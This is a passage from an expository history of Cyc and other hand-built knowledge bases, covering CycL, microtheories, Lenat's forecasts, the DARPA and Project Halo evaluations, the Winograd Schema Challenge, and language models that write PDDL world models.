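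Lenat and colleagues expected the same knowledge to ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Copying and editing an existing entry is often quicker than writing a new one, but a system with a few hundred entries seldom has one that is close enough, while a very large knowledge base nearly always would. They expected that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to understand ordinary text and could then learn by reading. Lenat often compared the hand-entered knowledge to the water that primes a pump.

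The hypothesis therefore makes separate predictions about brittleness and learning, and one could be true without the other. A large knowledge base might keep expert systems from making absurd mistakes without enabling them to learn by reading a newspaper.

### From the encyclopaedia to what it leaves out

The original plan was to encode a one-volume desk encyclopaedia. The team would first represent about 400 articles, each of a different type. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing similar entries, so most of the entry on tigers would come from the one on lions. At one paragraph per person per day, the work would take about 150 person-years.

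The first article the Cyc team tried was about coke, the fuel made by heating coal without air. They recorded that coke is grey, hard, porous and mostly carbon. Then they wrote down what the author had assumed readers already knew, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke. They also noted that nobody would make coke from coal unless the coke was worth more than what went into it. They were surprised by how much of the unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives. Explaining a common-sense fact could require further facts, but they found that the explanations soon reached basic facts about motivation, economics and everyday physics.

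Within about five years the team had decided that its main task was to record unstated knowledge. Lenat later called this "automating the white space in documents". In 1995 he gave such examples as that you have to be awake to eat and that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet. No reference book contains these facts, because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

The 1985 plan included a good way to find out whether common sense is small enough to finish writing down, which was to track how many new common-sense concepts each article needed. At the time, each new article needed dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the rate would level off at about one new concept for every ten articles. If it did not, they wrote, the knowledge base might keep exploding in size, and they would have to organize it differently. The team gave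 up this measure when it stopped working through articles. Cyc's later progress reports give the number of concepts and assertions entered, which does not show how much is left.

### Objects, events and contexts

Cyc's first language used frames, records in which each object has named slots such as "colour: grey". Frames were awkward for a fact like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what one country believes another one wants. The team therefore moved to a language based on first-order logic, with extensions for talking about relations and about other statements. In this language, CycL, an assertion is a list that begins with a relation. The examples here use simplified names:

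```
(isa Rover Dog)
(genls Dog Mammal)
```

The first line means that Rover is a dog, and the second that all dogs are mammals.

Events take more care. "John gave Mary a book" could be a relation between three things, (gave John Mary Book1), but then there is nowhere to put the date. If the builders add a fourth place for it, they must revise every existing assertion about giving, and next week somebody will want to record that it happened in a library. Cyc uses an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who treated an event as an object with properties of its own:

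```
(isa Event1 Giving)
(giver Event1 John)
(receiver Event1 Mary)
(gift Event1 Book1)
(place Event1 Library1)
```

Anyone can add a line without changing the others, so this notation is elaboration tolerant. An event can also have its own start and end, so a builder can state that a cholera patient is losing fluid while a drug is working, which MYCIN could not represent. Cyc has general rules about time as well. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a document from Cycorp, the company Lenat set up to continue the project, includes the rule that a cause starts no later than its effects.

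Each assertion originally had a certainty factor, as in MYCIN. This became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, because they used the fourth or fifth decimal place to rank one rule slightly above another. The team dropped the numbers except where it had statistics. Most assertions are now true by default, and others record that one assertion is more likely than another. The inference engine collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. For example, the rule that birds fly gives Cyc an argument that a particular bird can fly, but if somebody adds that the bird is a penguin, Cyc has a stronger argument that it can't.

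Cyc also divides its knowledge into microtheories, bundles of assertions that each hold in one context. "You can usually see people's noses" belongs to a context that assumes adequate light and people who can see. In the context of total darkness, Cyc can assert "you cannot see anything" without contradiction, because an assertion can move to another context only if its assumptions go with it. The team could also keep several theories of time in separate microtheories, so it never had to settle on one. Cycorp compares this to treating the earth as flat in everyday life while knowing that it is round. When a chain of reasoning reaches a contradiction between distant contexts, Cyc stops reasoning in that direction.

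Microtheories don't solve the qualification problem, because someone must still list each context's assumptions, and a missing assumption is as easy to overlook as a missing exception. Choosing a microtheory for each new piece of knowledge also adds work. There were more than 20,000 microtheories by 2010, when Jordi Conesa and colleagues reported that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one.

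### How Wellington heard the news

Lenat and colleagues borrowed a test passage from McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Most readers take it for granted that Wellington was alive when Napoleon died, though the passage doesn't mention it. In simplified CycL, the passage becomes:

```
(isa Death1 Dying)
(personDying Death1 Napoleon)
(place Death1 StHelena)
(isa Sadness1 BecomingSad)
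(personSaddened Sadness1 Wellington)
(cause Sadness1 Death1)
```

The last line is a guess, true only by default, because the passage gives no reason for Wellington's sadness. The inference needs four pieces of common sense, slightly reworded here:

- IF an event saddens a person, THEN the person witnessed it or heard of it.
- IF a person witnesses or hears of an event, THEN the person is alive at that time, which is no earlier than the event.
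- A person lives for a single unbroken period.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.

The first rule implies that Wellington witnessed or heard of Napoleon's death. The second implies that he was alive when he did so, and that this was no earlier than the death. Suppose Cyc also has the facts that Wellington fought at Waterloo in 1815 and that Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was then alive before the death and either at the time of it or later, so the third rule implies that he was alive when Napoleon died. If he was in England at that moment, the fourth rule implies that he was not on St Helena, so he must have heard about the death rather than witnessed it.

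If somebody adds to Cyc the fact that Wellington was sad because his horse had died, Cyc can withdraw the assumed cause, and it loses its basis for concluding that he had heard about Napoleon. In a microtheory for ghost stories, the second rule would not hold.

The team also wanted Cyc to explain why Wellington would have heard of Napoleon's death. They gave it a rough tree of human goals, including curiosity and the wish to seem important, since bringing such news to a powerful man would please him and flatter the messenger. They pointed out that nobody would expect Wellington to hear of the death of Napoleon's barber. The team worked out all this knowledge with the passage in front of them, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

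### The melted statue

In 2001 the journalist Clive Thompson reported that Cyc had apparently inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Cyc had been correctly told that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but it applied the same rule to the statue. Nobody had entered the fact that a statue must more or less keep its shape, because nobody had imagined that Cyc would need it.

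Aristotle used a bronze statue to distinguish a thing's matter from its form. Cyc's builders recorded that half a piece of coke is coke because of this distinction. Lenat's 1995 article adds that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. These facts are about cutting, so they don't cover melting.

A builder could fix the mistake with a more general rule that a thing which depends on its shape stops being that kind of thing when it loses its shape. The rule also works for ice sculptures and chocolate rabbits. But it fails for a crumpled shirt, which is still a shirt, so the builder must then specify how much of its shape a shirt can lose.

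This is the same kind of failure as the rusty car diagnosed with measles, but it happened in the general knowledge that Lenat expected to catch such failures in specialist programs. It is only one anecdote, and the builders could fix the mistake. The hypothesis requires such mistakes to become rarer as the knowledge base grows.

### A thousand ways to reason

In *Douglas Lenat*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat distinguished between how a program can use knowledge at all and how it can do so quickly enough. He thought formal logic had answered the first question because it provides a mechanical procedure for drawing conclusions. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023) thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem.

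The choice of CycL as the language made this search harder. In first-order logic, a program with unlimited time can find everything that follows from its premises. CycL is a higher-order language, so it can also express general statements about relations and properties. The team wanted this because people make such statements all the time, and they accepted that no program can find every consequence in full higher-order logic, however long it runs.

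The team wrote special reasoning modules to get answers in a reasonable time. For example, Cyc might contain the facts that lunch took place during a meeting, the meeting during a conference, and the conference during May. A general theorem prover applies the rule "IF A is during B and B is during C, THEN A is during C". With 1,000 such facts, it may have to consider up to a million pairs. A module written for such relations can store them as a network and follow the links from lunch to May in three steps. Cycorp describes one module that stores relations of this kind and another that balances chemical equations.

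A module can also save people from writing rules. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995, which make nearly 500,000 pairs. Instead of entering a rule for each pair, such as "doctors are rarely plumbers", the team entered one general assertion that two occupations are more or less independent unless one is a kind of the other.

By Lenat's count, Cyc had two ways of representing knowledge and reasoning with it in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually over 1,100. These reasoning modules share a workspace, much like the one in Baars's theory of consciousness. When a module makes progress, it posts the result there, and the others work on the simpler problem that remains. By 2007 the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster with its most general theorem prover turned off, and in 2010 they turned it off permanently.

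Cyc's builders met the same difficulty as Dennett's imaginary robots. As the knowledge base grew, general search became useless. The builders got round this well enough for Cyc to keep working, which is evidence against the view that relevance is an absolute barrier. But the solution took a lot of labour, because they had to get efficient ways of reasoning out of experts along with other knowledge. When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, they asked a human expert how he had solved it so quickly and wrote his shortcut into the program.

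Even with more time, Cyc may never find a conclusion that follows from its knowledge base if no module covers the steps needed to reach it.

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues assumed that AI researchers already understood enough about representation and inference to build Cyc. In a 2021 account, Cycorp wrote that, besides slow computers, 150 bottlenecks and missing technologies had held back expert systems. The company admits that its staff discovered them by having "painfully tripped over" them. Cycorp claims to have solved them all, but the 1985 assumption was clearly wrong.

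### Forecasts and results

Lenat and his colleagues made dated forecasts in their own articles in 1985, 1990 and 1995. Lenat gave the 2001 forecast to journalists, including Thompson, and made the 2016 claim to MIT Technology Review, which published it in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

| Year | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues would encode about 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 1993 or soon after | The team changed the plan, and by 1995 had written about a million axioms in about 100 person-years |
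| 1990 | Lenat and Guha argued that the project might conclude in five years | In 1995 Cyc was still "moving toward the transition point" where it could support learning |
| 1995 | Lenat had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years | By 2001 Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, and staff still had to tutor it |
| 2001 | With the public's help, Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and know all that humanity knows by about 2011 | Cycorp counted more than 25 million assertions in 2021 |
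| 2016 | Cyc was essentially done, apart from knowledge of specialist fields | Cyc had grown to about 30 million assertions by the early 2020s, with no public sign that it was learning by itself |

The total of 30 million comes from *Cyc*, a long critical history that Yuxi Liu published on his own site in April 2025. He also puts the effort at 2,000 person-years and the cost at $200 million. He compiled these totals from figures that Lenat and Cycorp released over the decades. Cycorp gives more than 2,000 person-years and $250 million. On either account, the labour was over 13 times the 1985 estimate, though for a much larger job than one encyclopaedia.

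Liu concludes that Cyc has failed and shows no evidence of general intelligence. He adds that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Because of that secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether Cyc never learned or whether it did and Cycorp never showed it. But if Cyc had been able to educate itself by reading, Cycorp would have had strong reason to demonstrate it.

The amount of knowledge that Cyc was said to need also kept rising. According to Lenat's 1995 article, the team set out to write a million axioms, which would be a critical mass for further learning. In 1991 the journalist Paul Wallich reported that Lenat expected the turning point at about 10 million facts. In 2001 Lenat thought Cyc would match a typical person's knowledge at 100 million assertions. Cyc passed the first two figures without any visible take-off in learning. The prediction about learning can't be tested unless someone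 names a size at which failure would count, because a defender can otherwise say that the true threshold is higher.

The number of assertions is not a good measure of competence either. Lenat called it a red herring in 1995, because one general rule can replace a million specific ones. Thirty million assertions in 2,000 person-years comes to about 60 per person per working day. But Lenat estimated in 2022 that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including interviews and testing, or six a day. If both figures are roughly right, most of the 30 million must be short facts, such as that surgeons are doctors, or material that software helped to add.

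### Lenat's defence

Lenat's group became an independent company, Cycorp, when the consortium wound down in the mid-1990s, and it outlasted most of the firms that had sold tools for expert systems. Cycorp claims hundreds of deployments for companies and government agencies. Customers evidently found the software worth paying for, but their reasons may have had little to do with common sense. A hospital or bank can benefit from a good way to search its databases even if the program cannot work out what happens to a statue when it melts.

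Cycorp also argues that each new application takes little extra work because the general knowledge is already there. For one network security system, it had to enlarge the knowledge base by only one ten-thousandth. With a knowledge base of 25 million assertions, that is 2,500 new ones, about five times as many as MYCIN had rules. The new system may have done far more than MYCIN, and many of the additions may have been simple. Still, the fraction is small mainly because Cyc is so large, and it does not show that the builders saved any work.

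Traceable reasoning is a stronger point. Cyc can turn its reasoning into English, so a user can check each step and correct any wrong rule. MIT Technology Review describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, in which Cyc would also explain why it chose each one. A doctor could then reject a patient chosen for a bad reason. But a trace shows only the knowledge Cyc used. In the statue example, it would have contained a true statement about bronze, and the user would have had to notice that it didn't mention shape.

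In the 1995 article, Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success", but saw no alternative. Almost nobody else would attempt such a project, though the Japanese Electronic Dictionary Research project built a large catalogue of concepts in the same period. Lenat recalled that its highest division was between things with souls and things without, and that large trees had souls while small ones did not. Its builders therefore had to enter facts such as "trees need water" twice, but he thought this did little harm. He concluded that a knowledge base can still work with poorly chosen categories, though some facts have to be repeated.

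The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was a friend of Doug Lenat and worked with him on a proposal to join Cyc to language models. In his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, he called Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation". He thought its biggest problem, from an academic point of view, was that it was proprietary. Cycorp had released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001, but withdrew it in 2017 because people were mistaking it for the whole of Cyc.

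In *A community-driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI*, which grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, Chaudhri, Baru, Bennett and colleagues (2025) write that the goal Lenat set for Cyc persists in AI. They call the lack of verifiable, general-purpose and widely available knowledge a critical deficiency. They propose an open infrastructure through which people can share separate modules of knowledge and use them in practical applications, rather than another single knowledge base.

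## 1994 to 2016: outside tests of large knowledge bases

Cyc's builders had prepared it for the passage about Wellington. Somebody else had to set the questions to find out how often it could cope with something they had not prepared it for. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, made an early, informal attempt in 1994. He visited the Cyc project, published a report on what he found, and called for more objective measures of its progress.

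The report damaged Cyc's reputation. In a later mailing-list exchange, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, one participant called the report "a pretty big black eye". He thought Cyc clearly could not yet apply common sense usefully in 1994, with half a million rules. Another participant retorted that if Pratt wanted better measures, he should create them himself.

One visit can prove very little either way, because the visitor asks only a few questions and makes them up himself.

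### A crisis in the Gulf

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid for a much larger test. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme ran for three years, cost $34 million and involved more than 15 universities, laboratories and companies. The aim was to make it possible to build knowledge bases of about a million rules quickly, partly by reusing old ones.

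In the main test, in June 1998, programs answered questions about an imaginary conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran that ends with the closing of the Strait of Hormuz. One sample question was what risks Iran would face in closing the strait, and the answer key listed five, including economic sanctions and a limited military response. Two contractors each led a team that built a system. Teknowledge's team used Cyc, while SAIC's combined Cyc's most general categories with knowledge from other sources, such as the CIA's *World Factbook*. A third company wrote the questions, and its staff and outside experts graded more than 1,500 answers by hand.

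Both teams had about 100 sample questions months in advance. The testers wrote the test questions by changing the country, the action or the target in these samples. This allowed billions of combinations, so the teams could not prepare each answer separately, but they knew what form the questions would take.

| Batch | Perfect answers, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Sample questions, known for months | Teknowledge nearly 80%, SAIC nearly 70% |
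| First new batch | about 60% for both |
| The same batch four days later, after repairs | about 70% for both |
| Second new batch, similar to the first | about 60% for both |

The repairs raised the share of perfect answers by about ten points, but on the next batch of new questions the share fell back to its starting level. The average score over all questions, however, was about as high on this second batch as on the first batch after repairs, and the evaluators concluded that the improvements were general. The repairs may have helped the systems answer more questions without improving the typical answer, which would explain both results. The testers then changed the story of the conflict and repeated the cycle. Scores again rose after repairs, and the average again held up on new questions.

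Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's and got more of them right in every batch. This is good evidence that Cyc was useful, but not that any particular part of it was, because the two systems also used different inference engines and SAIC's contained some of Cyc too. Neither system did very well on a stricter measure, which scored each question by the lowest of its marks for the answer, the explanation, the sources and the formal version of the question.

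A second test was about getting around obstacles such as a destroyed bridge. A team from George Mason University nearly doubled its knowledge base in two weeks, from 11,841 to 20,324 simple statements. The share of problems it attempted rose from 47.5 to 80 percent, with almost no loss of correctness. This was encouraging, given worries about the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. But a team from the University of Southern California, which attempted every problem and made more mistakes, warned that additions get harder as a knowledge base grows, because the pieces affect each other. For example, adding knowledge about clearing mines changes how a program has to reason about fording a river. The evaluators judged that both teams' systems performed at an expert level.

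The third test went worse. Programs had to work out what an army was doing from nearly 1.8 million simulated reports of vehicle movements. They found 64 to 85 percent of the convoys, but they correctly or almost correctly identified the type of only about 10 to 15 percent of the military sites. The simulated data, rather than the knowledge bases, may explain the poor results, since it seemed to contain few of the patterns that real movements would have. No human analyst tried the same problems, so nobody knows what a good score would have been.

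Teams often reused old knowledge, but doing so took work. Before SAIC's team could use Cyc's general categories, SRI and Stanford had to write a program to translate them. The team then had to rewrite many of the relations as functions, because SRI's theorem prover handled functions more efficiently.

### Seventy pages of chemistry

Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, organized a stricter test a few years later. Its Project Halo was meant to lead to a program with much of the world's scientific knowledge. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes the first step, which was to find out how good the existing technology was by asking AI experts to represent 70 pages of chemistry. Vulcan took the pages from a college textbook and gave them to three teams, one from Cycorp, one from the company Ontoprise, and one led by SRI with help from Boeing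 and the University of Texas.

Each team had four months and 50 sample questions like those in the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take to earn college credit. Vulcan chose chemistry partly because it required little reasoning about uncertainty or diagrams. It therefore suited logic better than most domains, and it was unlikely to change in four months.

*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes how the SRI team worked. Four chemists condensed the 70 pages into 35 pages of laws and definitions. Engineers then encoded about 150 laws and 65 terms, with some laws requiring as many as 40 rules. The whole job took about 28 person-months. The team started with its own library of general knowledge, which was most useful for quantities and units of measurement. They estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the finished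 knowledge base was reused.

One exam question asks what happens when somebody mixes solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. SRI's system reasoned as follows:

- Both substances are ionic compounds, which consist of a positive part and a negative part. A reaction between two ionic compounds is, by definition, a metathesis reaction.
- In a metathesis reaction, the positive part of each substance joins the negative part of the other. The products are therefore nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate.
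- According to a table in the textbook, nickel hydroxide does not dissolve in water.
- A product that does not dissolve is a precipitate, so nickel hydroxide will precipitate.

This is a small causal model. Nobody had to write a rule specifically for nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide, and the system could combine the same laws to answer questions about other pairs of substances.

Ontoprise's team first encoded the textbook without looking at Vulcan's sample questions. The system could then handle only about 30 percent of those questions, and the team revised the knowledge base until it could handle about 70 percent. The first encoding evidently lacked much of what a student needs to answer a question, and the team discovered what was missing only by trying questions.

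### The exam

At the end of the four months, Vulcan isolated the three systems on its own computers and released 100 new questions. Fifty were multiple choice, 25 required detailed answers, mostly calculations, and 25 were "free-form" questions about understanding, some of them deliberately a little beyond the syllabus. Counting each part of a question separately, there were 168 marks for correct answers and another 168 for explanations. Three chemistry professors graded every answer.

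Each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language, so the systems didn't have to process English. A committee checked that the translations left nothing out and added nothing that would help the systems answer.

| System | Correct answers | Explanations | Time taken in the exam | Time taken by an improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% | about 5 hours | 30 to 40 minutes |
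| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% | about 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% | over 12 hours | about 27 hours |

Barker and colleagues equate SRI's 49 percent with a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, which is enough for course credit at many good universities. The average student scored 2.82. They admit the comparison is rough, because the systems had to learn only part of the syllabus and lost no marks for wrong answers. Unlike students, the systems also had help reading the questions.

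Even so, this was much closer to a proper test than anything Cyc had faced in 1994. The systems did better than Vulcan had expected, but they still lost at least half the marks through wrong or missing answers, in a subject chosen to suit them. A system that got an answer wrong could seldom produce a convincing explanation for it, which gave some warning of the error, though a student would find that warning less useful than a chemistry professor would.

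SRI's system earned 70 percent of the marks for multiple-choice answers, 42 percent for detailed answers and 35 percent for free-form ones. Its score seems to have declined fairly gently on the questions beyond the syllabus, where it might have collapsed if the system had been as brittle as the skin-disease program in Lenat's story. But the three sections also differed in format and difficulty, so the decline is not a clean measure of how the system performed at the edge of its scope.

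### What Cyc's general knowledge added

Lenat hypothesized that general knowledge would help a program answer questions its specialist rules did not cover. The free-form section was a fair place to look for this effect, since some of its questions required a little common sense. Cycorp's system had about 15,000 concepts, only 1,000 of them new for the project, and its knowledge base was roughly a hundred times as large as either of the others. Ontoprise had started from nothing and used 345 axioms to answer the questions.

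Cycorp came last overall, and SRI did markedly better on the free-form section. The project's evaluators found no measurable advantage from Cyc's additional knowledge, though they had expected Cyc to do better in that section.

Some of Cycorp's problems had little to do with knowledge. When its system could not prove any of the five choices in a multiple-choice question, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, and sometimes it returned several letters and got no marks. On the detailed questions, where this didn't matter, it did slightly better than the other systems. Its explanations were rarely incorrect, but some ran to more than 16 pages, with the chemistry buried among trivial steps. Cycorp also used only part of Cyc, and its team had no chemists. The result therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does count against the hope that a large store of general knowledge will improve the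 answers to new questions without much further work on how to use it.

The running times bear on the philosophers' question of what happens to a reasoner as its knowledge grows. During the exam, a fault in memory use crashed the server running Cycorp's system, and the system then ran until it reached the time limit. Cycorp's improved version still took 180 times as long as Ontoprise's. The evaluators thought the size of the knowledge base explained some of the difference. Nobody ran the same engine on a small and a large version of the same knowledge base, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from size.

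### Why the chemistry systems failed

Before the exam, the teams listed the ways such systems can fail. Afterwards, they tried to assign each lost mark to an item on the list. Many of the failures fit the four kinds that affect hand-built models generally.

The systems had many facts about chemicals but little knowledge of the methods of chemistry. Several had large gaps concerning net ionic equations, which show only the particles that take part in a reaction. None could explain why chemists may use approximations in certain calculations, or when these lead to serious errors.

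Unstated exceptions also caused trouble. SRI's engineers had assumed that any question requiring an ionic equation would be about chemicals in solution, but one question concerned a chemical heated to 300°C. Failures of this kind typically involve exceptions like this one, which a chemist would probably add while keeping the assumption as a rule of thumb.

A more interesting case is a question about phenol, a very weak acid, in a very dilute solution. Students had to calculate the solution's pH, decide whether the value was acceptable, and explain what was wrong if it was not. The usual shortcut for a weak acid multiplies its equilibrium constant by its concentration and takes the square root to get the concentration of hydrogen ions:

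√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This corresponds to a pH of about 7.4. But a pH above 7 is alkaline, and adding an acid to pure water cannot make it alkaline. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that water produces by itself, at a concentration of about 10⁻⁷. Usually the acid produces so many more that this makes no difference. Here it produces fewer, and including water's ions gives a pH of about 6.97.

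All three systems failed badly on this question. The evaluators suggested that it required a system to reason about its own methods, which none of them could do. It is also a clear example of the qualification problem. The shortcut works for chemists because they know when it doesn't apply. A system without that knowledge can calculate that an acid is alkaline without detecting the error.

Cycorp's system was the only one to run out of time, but all three systems sometimes had the necessary knowledge and could not use it. One question asked for the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a large 3 in front of the formula. The systems treated these as different concepts, but they had no method for working out how two concepts differ, so more time wouldn't have helped.

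Four months was too short for the knowledge to go out of date, so the test didn't measure upkeep. But some of the knowledge was plainly wrong from the start. SRI's engineers entered a rule that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept electrons from others), which Barker and colleagues say any chemist knows is false. They blame many of the errors on engineers encoding a subject they didn't understand. SRI was the only team to use professional chemists from the start, and it did best. The other two teams said they would use chemists next time. This is weak evidence, because there were only three teams and they differed in many other ways, but it agrees with what Feigenbaum and Forsythe had observed about the gap between experts and engineers.

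Encoding the material cost each team about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for 70 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million to encode, and the resulting system might answer half of the questions about it. Vulcan next planned to build tools that would let chemists, biologists and physicists enter knowledge themselves.

### The coverage of Cyc

Project Halo tested a selection from Cyc on one narrow subject. Twelve years later, Ernest Davis, who had set the egg-cracking problem, was still asking for a proper evaluation of the whole system. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) distinguishes a knowledge base's accuracy, the share of its statements that are true, from its coverage, the share of human knowledge that it contains or can infer.

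Davis presumed that Cyc's accuracy was close to 100 percent, because people had entered its facts by hand. He worried only that they might have used the same symbol in different senses. For example, one engineer might use "parent" for biological parents only, while another includes adoptive ones. Even if each enters only statements that are true in his own sense, the inference engine can combine them and conclude that an adopted child has inherited her adoptive father's blood group.

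People had entered the rule about Lewis acids by hand too, which is a reason for some caution here. But outsiders could check accuracy fairly easily by drawing a few hundred assertions at random and counting the false ones.

Coverage is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of everything that counts as common sense. Davis therefore proposed testing Cyc on several collections of problems, including the *Problem Page* and the inferences readers make when following short stories. For each failure, the testers would check whether Cyc contained the necessary knowledge. If it did, they would find out whether its methods of inference were too weak or too slow, or whether it had chosen a wrong answer over the right one. If the knowledge was missing, they would estimate the work needed to add it without spoiling other answers.

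He also wanted Cycorp to publish examples that Cyc could handle, along with variants to show why it did not go wrong. He wrote that the number published so far was "astonishingly small" and that most involved little more than sorting things into categories and ruling out nonsensical combinations. He thought that keeping a system from being distracted by the wrong rules was probably harder than giving it enough rules.

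Such a test would depend on Cycorp's help, because newcomers found Cyc hard to use and its internal workings even harder to inspect. ResearchCyc, the version available to researchers, had 500,000 concepts and five million facts. In a 2010 usability study cited by Davis, Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran found that its hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in places. Davis asked whether this depth was useful, an unavoidable result of Cyc's design, or carelessness that somebody should tidy up. The depth matters for coverage as well as convenience, since somebody who can't find the right microtheory may wrongly conclude that a fact is missing, or enter it where Cyc will never use it.

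Few researchers outside Cycorp used Cyc. Most preferred sources such as Wikipedia and WordNet, a large dictionary that links words by meaning. Davis compared this to mathematicians ignoring Mathematica and trying to extract algebra from Wikipedia articles. He wanted an evaluation of Cyc partly to find out whether researchers were foolishly neglecting a valuable tool or the tool did not meet their needs.

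### The Cleveland Clinic and the missing evidence

Cycorp's own evidence was more favourable. The company worked with the Cleveland Clinic to build a program that let medical researchers type questions about patients in ordinary English. The program turned each question into a formal query, filling in some of what the researcher had left unsaid, and then searched the clinic's databases. In 2010 Lenat and others from the company and the clinic reported that they had needed to extend Cyc by only about 2 percent for the project.

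Cycorp and SRI measured different things, so the claim does not necessarily conflict with SRI's estimate that it had reused 10 to 20 percent. SRI counted how much of its finished chemistry knowledge base came from earlier work, while Cycorp compared its additions with the whole of Cyc, as it did for its network security system. To compare the projects, someone would have to count how many of the rules Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had existed beforehand.

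Davis accepted that Cycorp's customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had been funding the company for 30 years, but he found it hard to know what their satisfaction meant without knowing how they used Cyc.

The lack of a published evaluation is some evidence that Cyc's coverage was poor, but not proof that it would have failed one. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and Cyc had no single task on which to score it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would publish a test half the time if its system had excellent coverage and one time in ten if the coverage was poor. Somebody who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then lower the chance of excellent coverage from 50 percent to about 36 percent after seeing no test. The change would be smaller if companies were more secretive. Nobody could tell from the lack of a test whether Cyc's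 weakness was missing knowledge, slow inference or an awkward interface, and each would require a different remedy. Davis thought that four or five outside experts could carry out the evaluation in several months of work each, spread over a couple of years, if Cycorp lent them somebody who knew the system.

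## 2019 to 2026: language models and machine-written world models

When Davis asked for a proper test of Cyc in 2016, there was little to compare it with, because no other program had tried to cover as much everyday knowledge. Language models changed that within a few years. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Nobody writes down its facts or rules, so if it has a world model, that model came from training and is spread over millions or billions of numbers that people can't read directly. Researchers have since used language models in place of hand-built world models, and also to write world models.

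### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test that seemed to require common sense. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big in one sentence and too small in the other. The program has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. This is easy for anyone who knows how containers work, and a program that guesses will be right half the time.

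For years programs did no better than guessing on Winograd schemas. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1 percent on the original 285 examples in 2018. In 2019 the language model RoBERTa, after extra training on similar problems, scored 90.1 percent, about as well as people do. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues, reviews this history. Morgenstern had earlier written a 52-page formalization of how to crack an egg.

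The result is strong evidence against the view that somebody must write common sense down before a program can use it. RoBERTa's training text presumably left out the obvious facts that Lenat's team wrote down by hand, but a program can apparently recover many of them from how people write about other things.

Correctly identifying what a pronoun refers to in a Winograd schema is weak evidence of a reliable world model. A program may choose the right one of the two possible answers because certain words tend to occur together. Levesque paired the sentences to prevent this, but *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* concludes that the test still had weaknesses a program could exploit. Requiring programs to explain their answers would make this harder, but the questions would also be harder to write and the answers harder to mark. The test also doesn't involve prediction. A program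 can correctly identify the trophy as the object a pronoun refers to without being able to work out where the trophy will be after somebody puts it in the suitcase and carries the suitcase to the garage.

### From a description to a planning model

A language model can also write an explicit world model for another program to use. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, lists code generation as one of three ways to construct world models for software that acts through text, along with learning and prompting. In an early project, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had a language model write planning domains in PDDL, the notation descended from STRIPS, and relied on people to correct its errors. Later researchers automated part of the correction. The method now usually goes like this:

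1. A person describes the domain in English, including its properties and actions.
2. The language model writes a PDDL file, or ordinary program code, that gives the preconditions and effects of each action.
3. A conventional program checks the file and reports errors such as an unmatched bracket or an undeclared type.
4. The language model gets the error messages and rewrites the file. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the file passes or the attempts run out.
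5. A planner uses the finished file to search for plans.

One of the domains in Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Text2World*, has a robot that moves around a grid, picks up keys and unlocks doors. The short description of the move action gives only its purpose, which is to take the robot from one place to the next. The language model has to work out the rest. A good answer, slightly simplified, would be:

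```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at-robot ?from) (conn ?from ?to) (open ?to))
  :effect (and (at-robot ?to) (not (at-robot ?from))))
```

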